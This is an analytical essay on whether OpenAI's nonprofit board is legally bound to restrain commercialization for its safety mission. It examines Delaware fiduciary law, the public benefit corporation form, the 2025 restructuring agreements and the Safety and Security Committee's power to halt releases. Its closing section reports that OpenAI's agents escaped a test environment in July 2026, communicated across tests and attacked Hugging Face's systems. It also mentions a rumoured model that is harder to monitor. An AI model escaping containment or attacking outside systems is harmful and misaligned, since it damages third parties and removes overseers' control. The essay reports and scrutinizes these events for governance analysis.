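# Whether a duty to a safety mission could require an AI lab's board to restrain commercialization

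## The boards, their duties and the companies they govern

The directors of an artificial intelligence (AI) company sometimes have to decide whether to release a model that would earn a lot of money but that their safety staff want to hold back. Suppose the staff ask for three more months of testing, but a rival plans to launch in six weeks and the company is counting on the new revenue to pay for the computers that will train its next model. Directors of an ordinary company would treat this as a business question with some legal risk. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a nonprofit controls the business, and the nonprofit's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, though researchers dispute the exact definition.

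A legal duty to a safety mission might require the directors to hold back the model, or it might leave the decision to them. The answer depends on general charity and company law, mostly Delaware's, because OpenAI incorporated there.

### What a nonprofit's directors owe

Like a company, a nonprofit corporation can own property, hire staff, sign contracts and charge for its services, but it has no owners. The Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024) defines a nonprofit nonstock corporation as one that cannot issue stock and has no "membership interests", so no member holds a share of its profits or a right to its assets. A nonprofit hospital may end the year with a surplus, but it cannot pay that surplus out as a dividend. It must use the money for the charitable purpose stated in its founding documents. A board can try to change that purpose or dissolve the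 charity, but it must follow set procedures, which typically include notifying regulators (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, 2024).

OpenAI's stated purpose differs slightly between documents. The clause that Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz quote from its certificate of incorporation covers the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". Both wordings include distribution, but only the later one mentions safety.

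A charity has no owners, so its directors owe their duties to its purpose. The American Law Institute is a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers whose summaries of the law often guide courts. Its explanation, reproduced in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law*, is that most charities have no identifiable beneficiaries who could enforce the duties, so directors owe them to the charity's purposes and not to particular people.

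The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. Delaware judges nonprofit directors by the standards its courts developed for business companies; the law firm Foley & Lardner, writing about OpenAI, cites *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision, for this. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors must look at the material information and read critically what management gives them, and courts typically step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. In the release decision, that means reading the safety staff's findings and questioning the executives' account of them. A board might breach this duty if it approved the launch based on a two-line email, but it would probably meet the duty if it spent two days on the evidence and then launched anyway, even if the decision was unwise.

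The duty of loyalty forbids directors to use their position for their own gain. It also imposes positive obligations, and the State of Delaware describes loyalty as beginning with keeping the corporation to its charter. This restricts most companies little, because a typical charter permits any lawful business. A charity's charter names a purpose, so keeping to it rules out much more.

How much more the duty requires is open to argument. Aprill and Horwitz (2025), in *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*, take their rule from the American Law Institute: directors must act in what they reasonably believe to be "the best interests of the charity in light of its purposes". They read the last five words strictly, to mean that directors must advance the purposes even at the expense of other goals and other entities. A charity's own documents may modify the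 duty but cannot cancel it. Their main worry is directors with divided allegiances, such as those who sit on the boards of two related organizations, who can breach the duty without gaining personally. The law firm Foley & Lardner doubted that OpenAI's directors could prefer the interests of "all of humanity" to the exclusion of those of the business's investors and employees. It cited no authority for the doubt, which is hard to reconcile with the terms that those investors had accepted (discussed below).

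Many lawyers add a duty of obedience, which requires directors to keep the organization faithful to its purpose. They disagree on whether it is a separate duty. *Nonprofit Governance*, a legal outline, cites a New York court that named the duty in a 1999 case about the Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital and an American Law Institute draft that avoided the term. Some courts treat the same obligation as part of the duty of loyalty.

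### How closely a court looks

*Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a chapter in an online casebook, distinguishes the "standard of conduct" (how a duty requires directors to behave) from the "standard of review" (how closely a judge will examine what they did). In Delaware, the standard of review depends first on whether the directors had conflicts of interest.

If most of the directors had no personal stake in the release decision, the business judgment rule applies. Under this rule, courts presume that informed, disinterested directors acting in good faith decided properly, even when the decision turns out badly. A judge would examine whether the directors studied the evidence, whether they stood to gain personally and whether they honestly believed they were serving the corporation, but not whether three more months of testing was the better idea. The presumption applies equally to a decision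 to hold the model and a decision to ship it.

If a majority had a conflicting interest, the court may instead apply entire fairness, which shifts the burden to the directors to prove that what they did was fair. Mayer Brown (2025) describes the test as a fair process that results in a fair price. The firm also explains that 2025 amendments to Delaware's corporation law created safe harbors, conditions under which a conflicted deal is protected from challenge. Entire fairness developed around transactions, such as a company buying land from one of its directors. It fits the terms of an investment more easily than the date of a product launch, which has no price for a judge to examine. Enhanced scrutiny falls between the two tests and applies to recurring situations in which conflicts are likely but less blatant.

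Courts can enforce these duties only if somebody has standing, meaning the legal right to bring a particular claim. A company's stockholders can sue over its directors' conduct, subject to various conditions, but a charity has no stockholders, and the people it serves usually lack standing. Aprill and Horwitz give the example of students who sue their universities to force them to sell certain investments. Courts routinely dismiss these suits for lack of standing, even though universities exist to educate students. The state's attorney general can sue on the beneficiaries' behalf. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

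### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's business arm and several of its rivals are now public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form between the charity and the ordinary company. A PBC is a for-profit company with stockholders, who can receive dividends and sell their shares. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The directors must then balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

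The statute does not rank the three, and it gives directors wide discretion. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The public benefit does not give the people it is meant to help a right to sue. Only stockholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue the board for failing to balance the three; in a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

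PBC directors may put money second, as a recent ruling confirms. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery decided for the first time that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not get the highest value for stockholders. A charity's directors are formally in a different position, because a charity does not exist to make money for stockholders.

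### OpenAI's changes of form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the most advanced research, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit. Outsiders and employees could invest in the subsidiary, but their returns were capped, with any surplus meant for the nonprofit. Investors also accepted an operating agreement under which the duty to the mission and to the principles of OpenAI's charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). Another clause advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" (quoted by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz). The nonprofit's board controlled all of these entities, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later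 with a largely new board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of some 700 employees had threatened to resign before his return.

TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that in December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC in which the nonprofit would only hold shares. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, OpenAI's initial proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, when news of the conversion came out. Researchers and academics wrote to her and to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, urging them to keep the nonprofit in charge.

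OpenAI backed down in May 2025 and announced, after discussions with both attorneys general, that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. It kept the rest of its plan, under which the for-profit arm would become a PBC and ordinary stock would replace the capped returns. OpenAI argued that the cap had suited a time "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" (quoted in TechRepublic). Frazier reports that some critics still objected that the new company might not have to put the mission ahead of profit, as the old operating agreement had required.

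OpenAI's current structure dates from 28 October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC). According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, both have the same mission. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that when the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Although it holds a minority stake, the Foundation has special voting rights that let it alone appoint Group's directors and replace them at any time.

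The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions in a memorandum and a statement of no objection, respectively (together, the restructuring agreements). One condition is that Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Another preserves the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board that can demand safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. In the opening example, Group's directors could approve the launch, the committee could stop it, and the Foundation could replace the directors who had voted for it.

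Mostly the same people would be making these decisions. Every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, was to sit on Group's board as well, though OpenAI committed to moving one more director off Group's board within a year. The Foundation, which might one day have to slow the company down, also holds nearly all its wealth in that company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, lists about $140.2 billion of equity in the business and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, both as of the end of 2025. The Foundation had started that year with about $14 million.

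Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a PBC with no parent charity whose purpose its directors must serve. A separate trust chooses part of its board, but the directors owe the balancing duty of a PBC.

### Three kinds of restraint

Restraint here means any choice to give up or delay commercial gain for the sake of the mission. The release decision is one example, and the law may well treat others differently.

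A board can slow releases by holding a finished model for more testing, releasing it to fewer customers or pausing a training run. The company loses revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival, but the board can usually reverse the decision within weeks. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can impose this kind of restraint directly because it has the power to halt releases.

**Refused investment terms.** Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, insist on board seats and on preferred shares that carry extra privileges. A board exercises restraint when it turns down terms that would weaken the mission's control over the business, though the company may raise less money or none as a result. Decisions about investment terms have longer effects than a delayed launch, because a signed contract binds later boards. Conflicts of interest are also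 easiest to find in these decisions, because directors or executives may own shares whose value depends on the deal.

A lab could stop building leading models and pursue its mission through safety research, grants or policy work. OpenAI's leaders have at times spoken as if this were compatible with their aim. Greg Brockman, its president, said in 2019 that the "goal isn't to be the ones to build it", and the company repeated in a May 2023 post that it need not be first to AGI. Frazier, who collects both statements, thinks they carry legal weight because courts in California and Delaware may consider evidence from outside an organization's founding documents when deciding whether it has kept to them. The argument against this kind of restraint, known here as the frontier argument, is that a lab must build and sell leading models to have any influence over how safely AI develops.

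## How a mission could become a duty to hold back

Anyone arguing that OpenAI's directors must hold back the model in the opening example would need four premises:

1. The nonprofit's stated purpose legally binds its directors.
2. The purpose is an outcome, AGI that benefits everyone, and building AGI is only one way to pursue it.
3. Releasing this model now would endanger that outcome.
4. The directors know that it would.

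If all four premises hold, directors who approve the release breach their duty. OpenAI's founding documents support the premises about its purpose fairly well. The weakest premise is that a particular release endangers the outcome, because directors can nearly always reply that it also helps the mission, for instance by keeping OpenAI influential (the frontier argument).

The closest anyone has come to making this case is a set of letters from Not for Private Gain (2025), a coalition of law professors, AI researchers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees. In April 2025 the coalition told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that OpenAI "is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission". It wanted to keep the nonprofit in control of the business and did not ask the attorneys general to delay any release. But its reading of OpenAI's mission matters here, because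 a board could hardly have a duty to stop the work its organization exists to do.

### The purpose in the certificate

A charity's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the corporation, states its purpose. Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that a charity needs a court's permission to move existing assets to a different purpose, and that the attorney general takes part in the case. The court must first find that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. Even then, it can approve only a purpose close to the original.

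OpenAI has not claimed to be free of its purpose. Its lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, that the nonprofit had always operated "exclusively for its charitable purpose". They disputed narrower points, such as the petitioners' claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

The purpose, as Chan Loui quotes it, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The next phrase, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research", lists ways to do this, so a nonprofit could pursue the purpose by only funding other people's research. The corporation "may also" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology", and it will seek to distribute the results for the public benefit "when applicable". These clauses don't require OpenAI to build AGI,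 sell it or get there first, but they don't require it to wait either. Safety appears only among the things the corporation may support.

In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz concluded that the purpose is "to protect humanity, not to win the race to achieving AGI". This mattered in 2025 because OpenAI said it could not raise enough money while the nonprofit stayed in charge. A shortage of money might make it impracticable to reach AGI first, but OpenAI could keep working at a slower pace to make AGI beneficial whenever it arrives.

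OpenAI's lawyers quoted the phrase about ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, but elsewhere in the same letter they gave the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". On that wording, a lab that stopped trying to build AGI would be abandoning its purpose. But a lawyer's paraphrase does not amend a certificate. According to Chan Loui, OpenAI also appeared to defend its original plan, in which the nonprofit would have given up control and made grants, by arguing that it would change the nonprofit's activities but not its purpose. If running an AI business is only an activity, the board can slow or end that business without changing the purpose.

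Not for Private Gain explains that courts in Delaware and California read certificates much as they read contracts. Delaware judges apply the plain meaning and look at outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California judges will consider outside evidence if the words could reasonably have the meaning it supports. Greg Brockman's 2019 remark that OpenAI's goal was not to be the one to build AGI would therefore be easier to use as evidence in California.

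### The word "safely"

In February 2026 several writers reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission. The change was in the yearly tax return that American charities file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which includes a brief description of the charity's mission or main activities. Willison (2026), a software developer, collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

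In 2016 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology". In 2021 it changed its stated mission to building general-purpose AI itself, and in 2022 it added the word "safely", so that the goal was AI that "safely benefits humanity". For 2024 it shortened the mission to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, dropping both "safely" and a phrase about being "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier filing had contained "safely", but in the texts Willison collected, the word appears only for 2022 and 2023.

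The answer on the form has some legal weight, since the IRS can use it when judging whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. But OpenAI writes the answer each year and can change it without permission, whereas it would need a court's approval to use its existing assets for a new purpose. Shortening the answer did not change the certificate or the directors' duties. A lawyer could still offer the old and new versions as evidence of how OpenAI's leaders understood their purpose.

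A scholar of nonprofit accountability argued in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* that the boards will now be hard to hold to safety because neither organization's mission mentions it. This probably gives the tax form too much importance, since the certificate that Chan Loui quotes and the longer version of the mission that Delaware's Department of Justice published with the restructuring both refer to safe development. The restructuring agreements also contain separate conditions on safety.

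From 2021 to 2023, OpenAI told the IRS that its mission was to *build* AI, which favors a board that wants to keep building. The 2024 answer states only the outcome, as the certificate does. This edit weakened the case for testing a product longer, but it also had a less noticed effect: it slightly strengthened the case that OpenAI could stop competing to build AI and remain faithful to its mission.

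### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's most specific promise of restraint is in its Charter, a short statement of principles first published in April 2018, according to Willison. OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

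As of late 2026, the timing part of this trigger looks close to being met. Not for Private Gain quotes a January 2025 interview in which Sam Altman said AGI would "probably" arrive during the coming presidential term. That term ends in January 2029, a little over two years away, so by Altman's forecast some lab may be near the better-than-even threshold.

The other parts are easier for OpenAI to dispute. The promise applies only if another project is ahead, and OpenAI can say that it is level or ahead itself. It can also deny that any rival is value-aligned. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers complained of competitors, such as xAI, Meta and Google, with no charitable commitment to AGI that benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused lab, would be harder to dismiss on that ground. The Charter also doesn't cover the case where several labs reach AGI at about the same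 time. OpenAI was already describing "a world of many great AGI companies" in May 2025, in a passage that Not for Private Gain (2025) quoted in a second letter to the attorneys general.

OpenAI's leaders have since defended competition in a way that is hard to reconcile with helping one project win. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. On this evidence, OpenAI could plausibly deny that the trigger has occurred, mainly because the Charter lets OpenAI itself judge every condition.

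Even a clear trigger might not create a legal duty. In October 2025 the attorneys general made OpenAI Group adopt the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomes this, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called it "one of the key concessions that we got". But the coalition also points out that the promise to stop and assist isn't in Group's certificate, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. If Group ignored the Charter altogether, an attorney general could still argue that it had broken the restructuring agreements.

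In April 2026, OpenAI published five newer principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and by June it was describing its work as guided by them. Euronews (2026) reports that they emphasize giving everyone access to AI. According to a comparison on Index.vn, a website of uncertain reliability, they don't mention stepping aside for a rival. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and the new principles do not release Group from its agreement to use the old ones. But if the comparison is right, the omission suggests that OpenAI's leaders do not expect to act on the promise to step aside.

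The Charter also gives directors a passage to cite against holding back. In it, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Its lawyers quoted the first part of that sentence to California's attorney general. The passage is compatible with the promise to stop if staying at the cutting edge is the general rule and the promise is an exception for the final stage. Lawyers often read a specific clause as limiting a general one.

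### Linking a release to harm

Even if a court accepts that the purpose binds the directors and does not require them to build AGI, the argument still has to connect one product launch to whether AGI will benefit humanity. *Not for Private Gain* takes its threshold from *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware decision on charity directors, under which a charity may not do anything that "poses a palpable and identifiable threat" to its goals.

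The plan the coalition fought might well have met this threshold. The nonprofit would certainly have lost control of the business, probably for good. The harm from launching a model before staff finish three more months of tests is less certain. The model might help somebody do serious damage or it might cause no trouble, and the revenue might pay for safety research. Every advanced model carries some risk, so a rule against any act that endangers the mission would forbid every release. A workable version of the premise has to be comparative: releasing the model now makes a good outcome less likely than holding it would, once the board accounts for what rivals will do in the meantime.

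This comparison is very hard to prove. Not for Private Gain tried a general version of it when it considered the argument that humanity would be better off if OpenAI reached AGI before its competitors. The coalition responded by criticizing OpenAI's record, alleging that the company had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and had broken a promise to give 20% of its computing resources to the team responsible for AGI safety. It also responded to the argument that an American company must reach AGI before a Chinese one, saying that OpenAI could lend its staff, computers and technology to another American lab or to the US government. These responses somewhat weaken the claim that OpenAI in particular must win, but they do not show that any single release makes matters worse.

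It is easier to prove what the directors know. Members of the SSC oversee OpenAI's safety processes, so they have access to the staff's findings. OpenAI Report Card, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, records that Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. In July, news had broken that OpenAI's models had hacked a startup, Hugging Face. After that, no director could easily claim not to know that the company's models can get out of control. Altman and Brockman themselves now write of a need "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

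But directors can know all this and still honestly believe that a particular release is safe enough. In the opening example, useful evidence would be much more specific, such as a written finding that the model helps novices make a weapon and that the planned safeguards fail in testing.

### Four claims about the board's duty

People who think the mission calls for restraint can mean quite different things. The table sets out four claims, from weakest to strongest.

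| Claim | Text it needs | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The board may restrain | A purpose that does not require building or selling AGI | Directors who studied the evidence, had no personal stake and acted in good faith |
| The board may not trade the mission for profit | A purpose that ranks above investors' returns | Proof that directors accepted harm to the mission in return for money |
| The board may not approve what it believes harms the mission | A duty to serve the purpose, whatever the competing motive | Proof of what the directors believed when they voted |
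| The board must adopt one particular restraint | A specific instruction, or a purpose that only one course of action could serve | Proof that the trigger occurred, or that every alternative would fail the mission |

OpenAI's texts clearly allow restraint. The certificate does not require the company to build or sell anything, and OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. Directors who read the staff's findings and then held back the model for three months would have strong support in these texts.

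The Foundation's board also may not trade the mission for profit. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, quotes the 2015 certificate, which says the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". *Not for Private Gain* accepts that the board may consider investors' and employees' interests where this serves the purpose, but says it may not favor them at the purpose's expense.

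The bar is narrower for Group's directors. In May 2025, Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to have the new company's certificate include a primary duty to the mission and the Charter. The memorandum published by the California Department of Justice (2025) gives the mission this priority only on safety and security issues, so the usual balancing applies to other matters, such as lobbying. The Foundation could dismiss a director who put profit first in a lobbying decision, but the coalition had warned in May that a replacement would owe the same balancing duty and might have to make the same choice.

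Proving that directors traded the mission for profit is difficult because the mission also needs money. OpenAI's lawyers argue that it cannot pursue AGI without investors' capital, or attract the right people without giving employees a financial stake. Board minutes would therefore prove little if they recorded only that the directors wanted revenue for the next training run, but they would be strong evidence if they recorded that the directors expected a launch to harm the mission and approved it so that a funding round could close.

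Directors could breach their duty to the mission without any profit motive. They might approve a launch they think harmful because they fear mass resignations, like those threatened at OpenAI in November 2023, or because they do not want to overrule the chief executive. Approval would be a breach if they believed the launch was worse for the mission than a delay, but not if they believed losing the staff would harm the mission even more. Because a claim for breach depends on the directors' private beliefs, a board might be tempted to avoid forming a view on whether a launch is harmful. The duty of care limits that tactic by requiring directors to read the safety evidence before they vote.

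Some lawyers doubt that a purpose this broad can bind a board. Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty to humanity "can constrain, discipline, or bind". OpenAI's lawyers made a milder version of this argument when they defended the restructuring as the product of the board's "careful consideration" of how to advance the mission. If many strategies might benefit humanity, the directors get to choose among them.

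The objection is a good one, but it weakens some claims more than others. A judge does not need a theory of what benefits humanity to find that directors expected harm and accepted it for money. But the breadth of the purpose becomes a serious problem when someone demands a particular restraint. Even two critics of the restructuring, Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, wanted Group's charter to spell out what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. Without that detail, a board asked for three more months of testing could choose six weeks, a release to a few hundred customers, or extra monitoring after launch, and defend any of them as serving the mission.

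Not for Private Gain's strongest claim is that "under certain circumstances, the mission might require" OpenAI not to compete. The coalition's example is the promise to stop and assist, which names a specific act but has uncertain legal force. A duty to hold back a particular model could also arise without such a promise. If the SSC found that the model was likely to cause a catastrophe, that no safeguard or limited release would prevent it, and that delay would not create a worse danger elsewhere, holding the model back would be the directors' only way to serve the mission.

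## OpenAI's rule that safety decisions may weigh only the mission

OpenAI's certificate gives its directors broad discretion to decide what will benefit humanity. The restructuring agreements of October 2025 narrow that discretion for safety decisions. California's terms are in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office (2025), and Delaware's statement of no objection sets nearly the same conditions. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The clauses give the Foundation the power to hold back a model, but none specifies when it must.

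### Which reasons the rule excludes

Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group's certificate must require its directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues. They may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". In the opening example, Group's directors could not consider the effect of an early launch on the share price, or a large customer's wish to have the model this quarter.

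A PBC's board must usually balance several interests, but the safety-only rule requires Group's board to consider only the mission when it makes safety decisions. The memorandum ties the rule to Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a company's certificate change how its board exercises its powers. An investor might argue that a certificate cannot remove the balancing duty in the PBC statute, though Group's investors can hardly claim surprise, because its certificate has contained the rule from the start.

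The rule limits the reasons directors may consider but leaves the decision to them. It sets no level of risk at which they must hold back a model and no minimum period of testing. Directors may still consider money that serves the mission, such as revenue for the safety team. But a board paper that listed investors' returns among the benefits of launching would be evidence of a breach, even though directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation are supposed to consider those returns.

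Directors can also believe that releasing models makes the world safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". A board that shared this view could follow the rule faithfully and still release almost everything.

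### What counts as a safety issue

The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues". The phrase covers issues anywhere in OpenAI's group of organizations, "including" everything that the SSC's members do or decide in that role. The word "including" suggests that the rule also applies to other decisions, but the memorandum gives no test for identifying them. The wording is also circular, because the committee's approval right extends to Group's "actions relating to safety and security".

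Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in a September review of the agreements that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The phrase is easy to apply to the launch of a model that safety staff want to hold, but other cases are harder. The coalition asks, for example, whether the SSC had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also mentions a rumor that Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming model, uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the rumor is true, somebody at OpenAI traded safety against cost long before any release decision, and may have considered it an ordinary engineering choice.

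On a very broad reading, the rule would govern every decision that affects how dangerous OpenAI's models are, including the size of its training runs and perhaps the fundraising that pays for them. That would leave little of the balancing duty that Group's directors have on other matters, so a court would probably reject that reading. Limiting the rule to questions the SSC chooses to take up seems too narrow. It would ignore the word "including", and executives could avoid the rule by keeping a question away from the committee. The most defensible reading is probably that the rule applies when directors make a decision about developing, testing or releasing a model and somebody has identified a specific risk. That would fit the SSC's task of overseeing safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment".

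### From a staff finding to a halted release

Suppose OpenAI's safety staff conclude that a new model needs three more months of testing. Their finding goes first to managers. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

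The finding then has to reach the SSC. Under the memorandum, the committee's chair may observe all meetings of Group's board and must receive any safety information that Group's board receives. The chair has no automatic right to see a finding that executives have not reported to Group's board. The Foundation can request access to Group's research and employees under a separate support agreement, but its directors have to know there is something to ask about.

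Once the committee knows of the finding, it can refuse approval, because a contract with Group must give it "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions. It can also require safeguards or halt the release, and executives cannot overturn a halt on the ground that the model stayed within the company's own risk thresholds.

OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that gave the committee its powers. The memorandum keeps the approval right "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring, but does not describe that practice. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee must approve a launch or the launch can go ahead unless the committee objects, how long a halt lasts, or whether the Foundation's full board can lift one. OpenAI must give California's attorney general a copy of the contract, so his office may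 know the answers.

The committee also needs time and expertise. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive in September. No clause in the memorandum directly requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly, although OpenAI Report Card claims that the memorandum requires this. But Group must provide, free of charge, the people and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board has the final word if they disagree. The Foundation could therefore get a dedicated safety staff by insisting on one, so if it has none, the most likely explanation is that its board has not insisted.

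If Group's executives resisted a halt, the Foundation could replace Group's directors by a vote of its own board. Stockholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, as Not for Private Gain explained in its November 2025 analysis, and stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation voted its original 26% against a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. Investors would therefore struggle to remove a director for holding back a model, at least while the Foundation keeps its special Class N shares. Critics want OpenAI to confirm that those shares will retain their powers after a stock market listing.

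Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, all but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on Group's board, so most of them would be dismissing themselves if they dismissed Group's directors. Several of the nine also have business interests connected to OpenAI. The memorandum bars the SSC's chair from Group's board but allows the committee's other members to serve on it.

The overlap between the boards should matter less than it first appears when everyone accepts that a question is about safety, because directors must then consider only the mission, whichever board they are sitting on. It matters more when they have to decide whether a question is about safety, because nine of them would be choosing between a rule that excludes investors' interests and one that includes them. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on their separate duties, taught by outside lawyers and Group's own chief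 compliance officer.

The Foundation also has a financial reason to favor speed. Its rights to further shares pay out only if Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not for Private Gain argues that this might bias the SSC's decisions about releases. Read literally, the safety-only rule excludes this interest too, because the Foundation is a stockholder of Group.

### What regulators and the public can see

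The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of Group, a change to Group's mission or a material cut in the Foundation's special voting rights. It must give the same notice before either organization moves its headquarters out of California. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority.

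Model releases are not on the 21-day list. Senior Group executives must be available to attend regular meetings every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year, so an attorney general might hear of a disputed launch at one of them. But a launch six weeks away could easily fall between two meetings. The list also does not expressly include deleting the safety-only rule from Group's certificate, but doing so would break the memorandum, which OpenAI cannot end without the attorney general's written consent.

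At least once a year, the public is supposed to get a report that demonstrates Group's "progress toward its mission". The memorandum does not require the report to mention the SSC or any safety decision, so OpenAI might try to comply with an account of medical research and cheap tutoring. Not For Private Gain calls for much more disclosure, including when and how the SSC has delayed models, what staff it has, and how executives informed it of safety incidents.

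No report had appeared by September 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, but "at least annually" most naturally means within a year, and the restructuring's first anniversary passed in late October.

### The committee's known delays

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said. He added that in many other cases the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

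So the committee has made OpenAI wait, as the opening example requires. But the public does not know which models it delayed, when or why. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so one or both formal delays may have come before the safety-only rule existed. Kolter also spoke of *requesting* delays, so the committee may never have ordered one. If executives always agree to its requests, it may be because they respect its authority or because it requests only delays they are willing to accept.

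Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation differently at the same trial. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He had been asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, so he may not have been thinking of the SSC. His description is still odd, because the SSC is a Foundation committee and can stop a launch.

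### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, took part.

According to Not For Private Gain's September review, OpenAI had several warnings. In May, a team noticed agents from separate tests communicating with each other but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI realized that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

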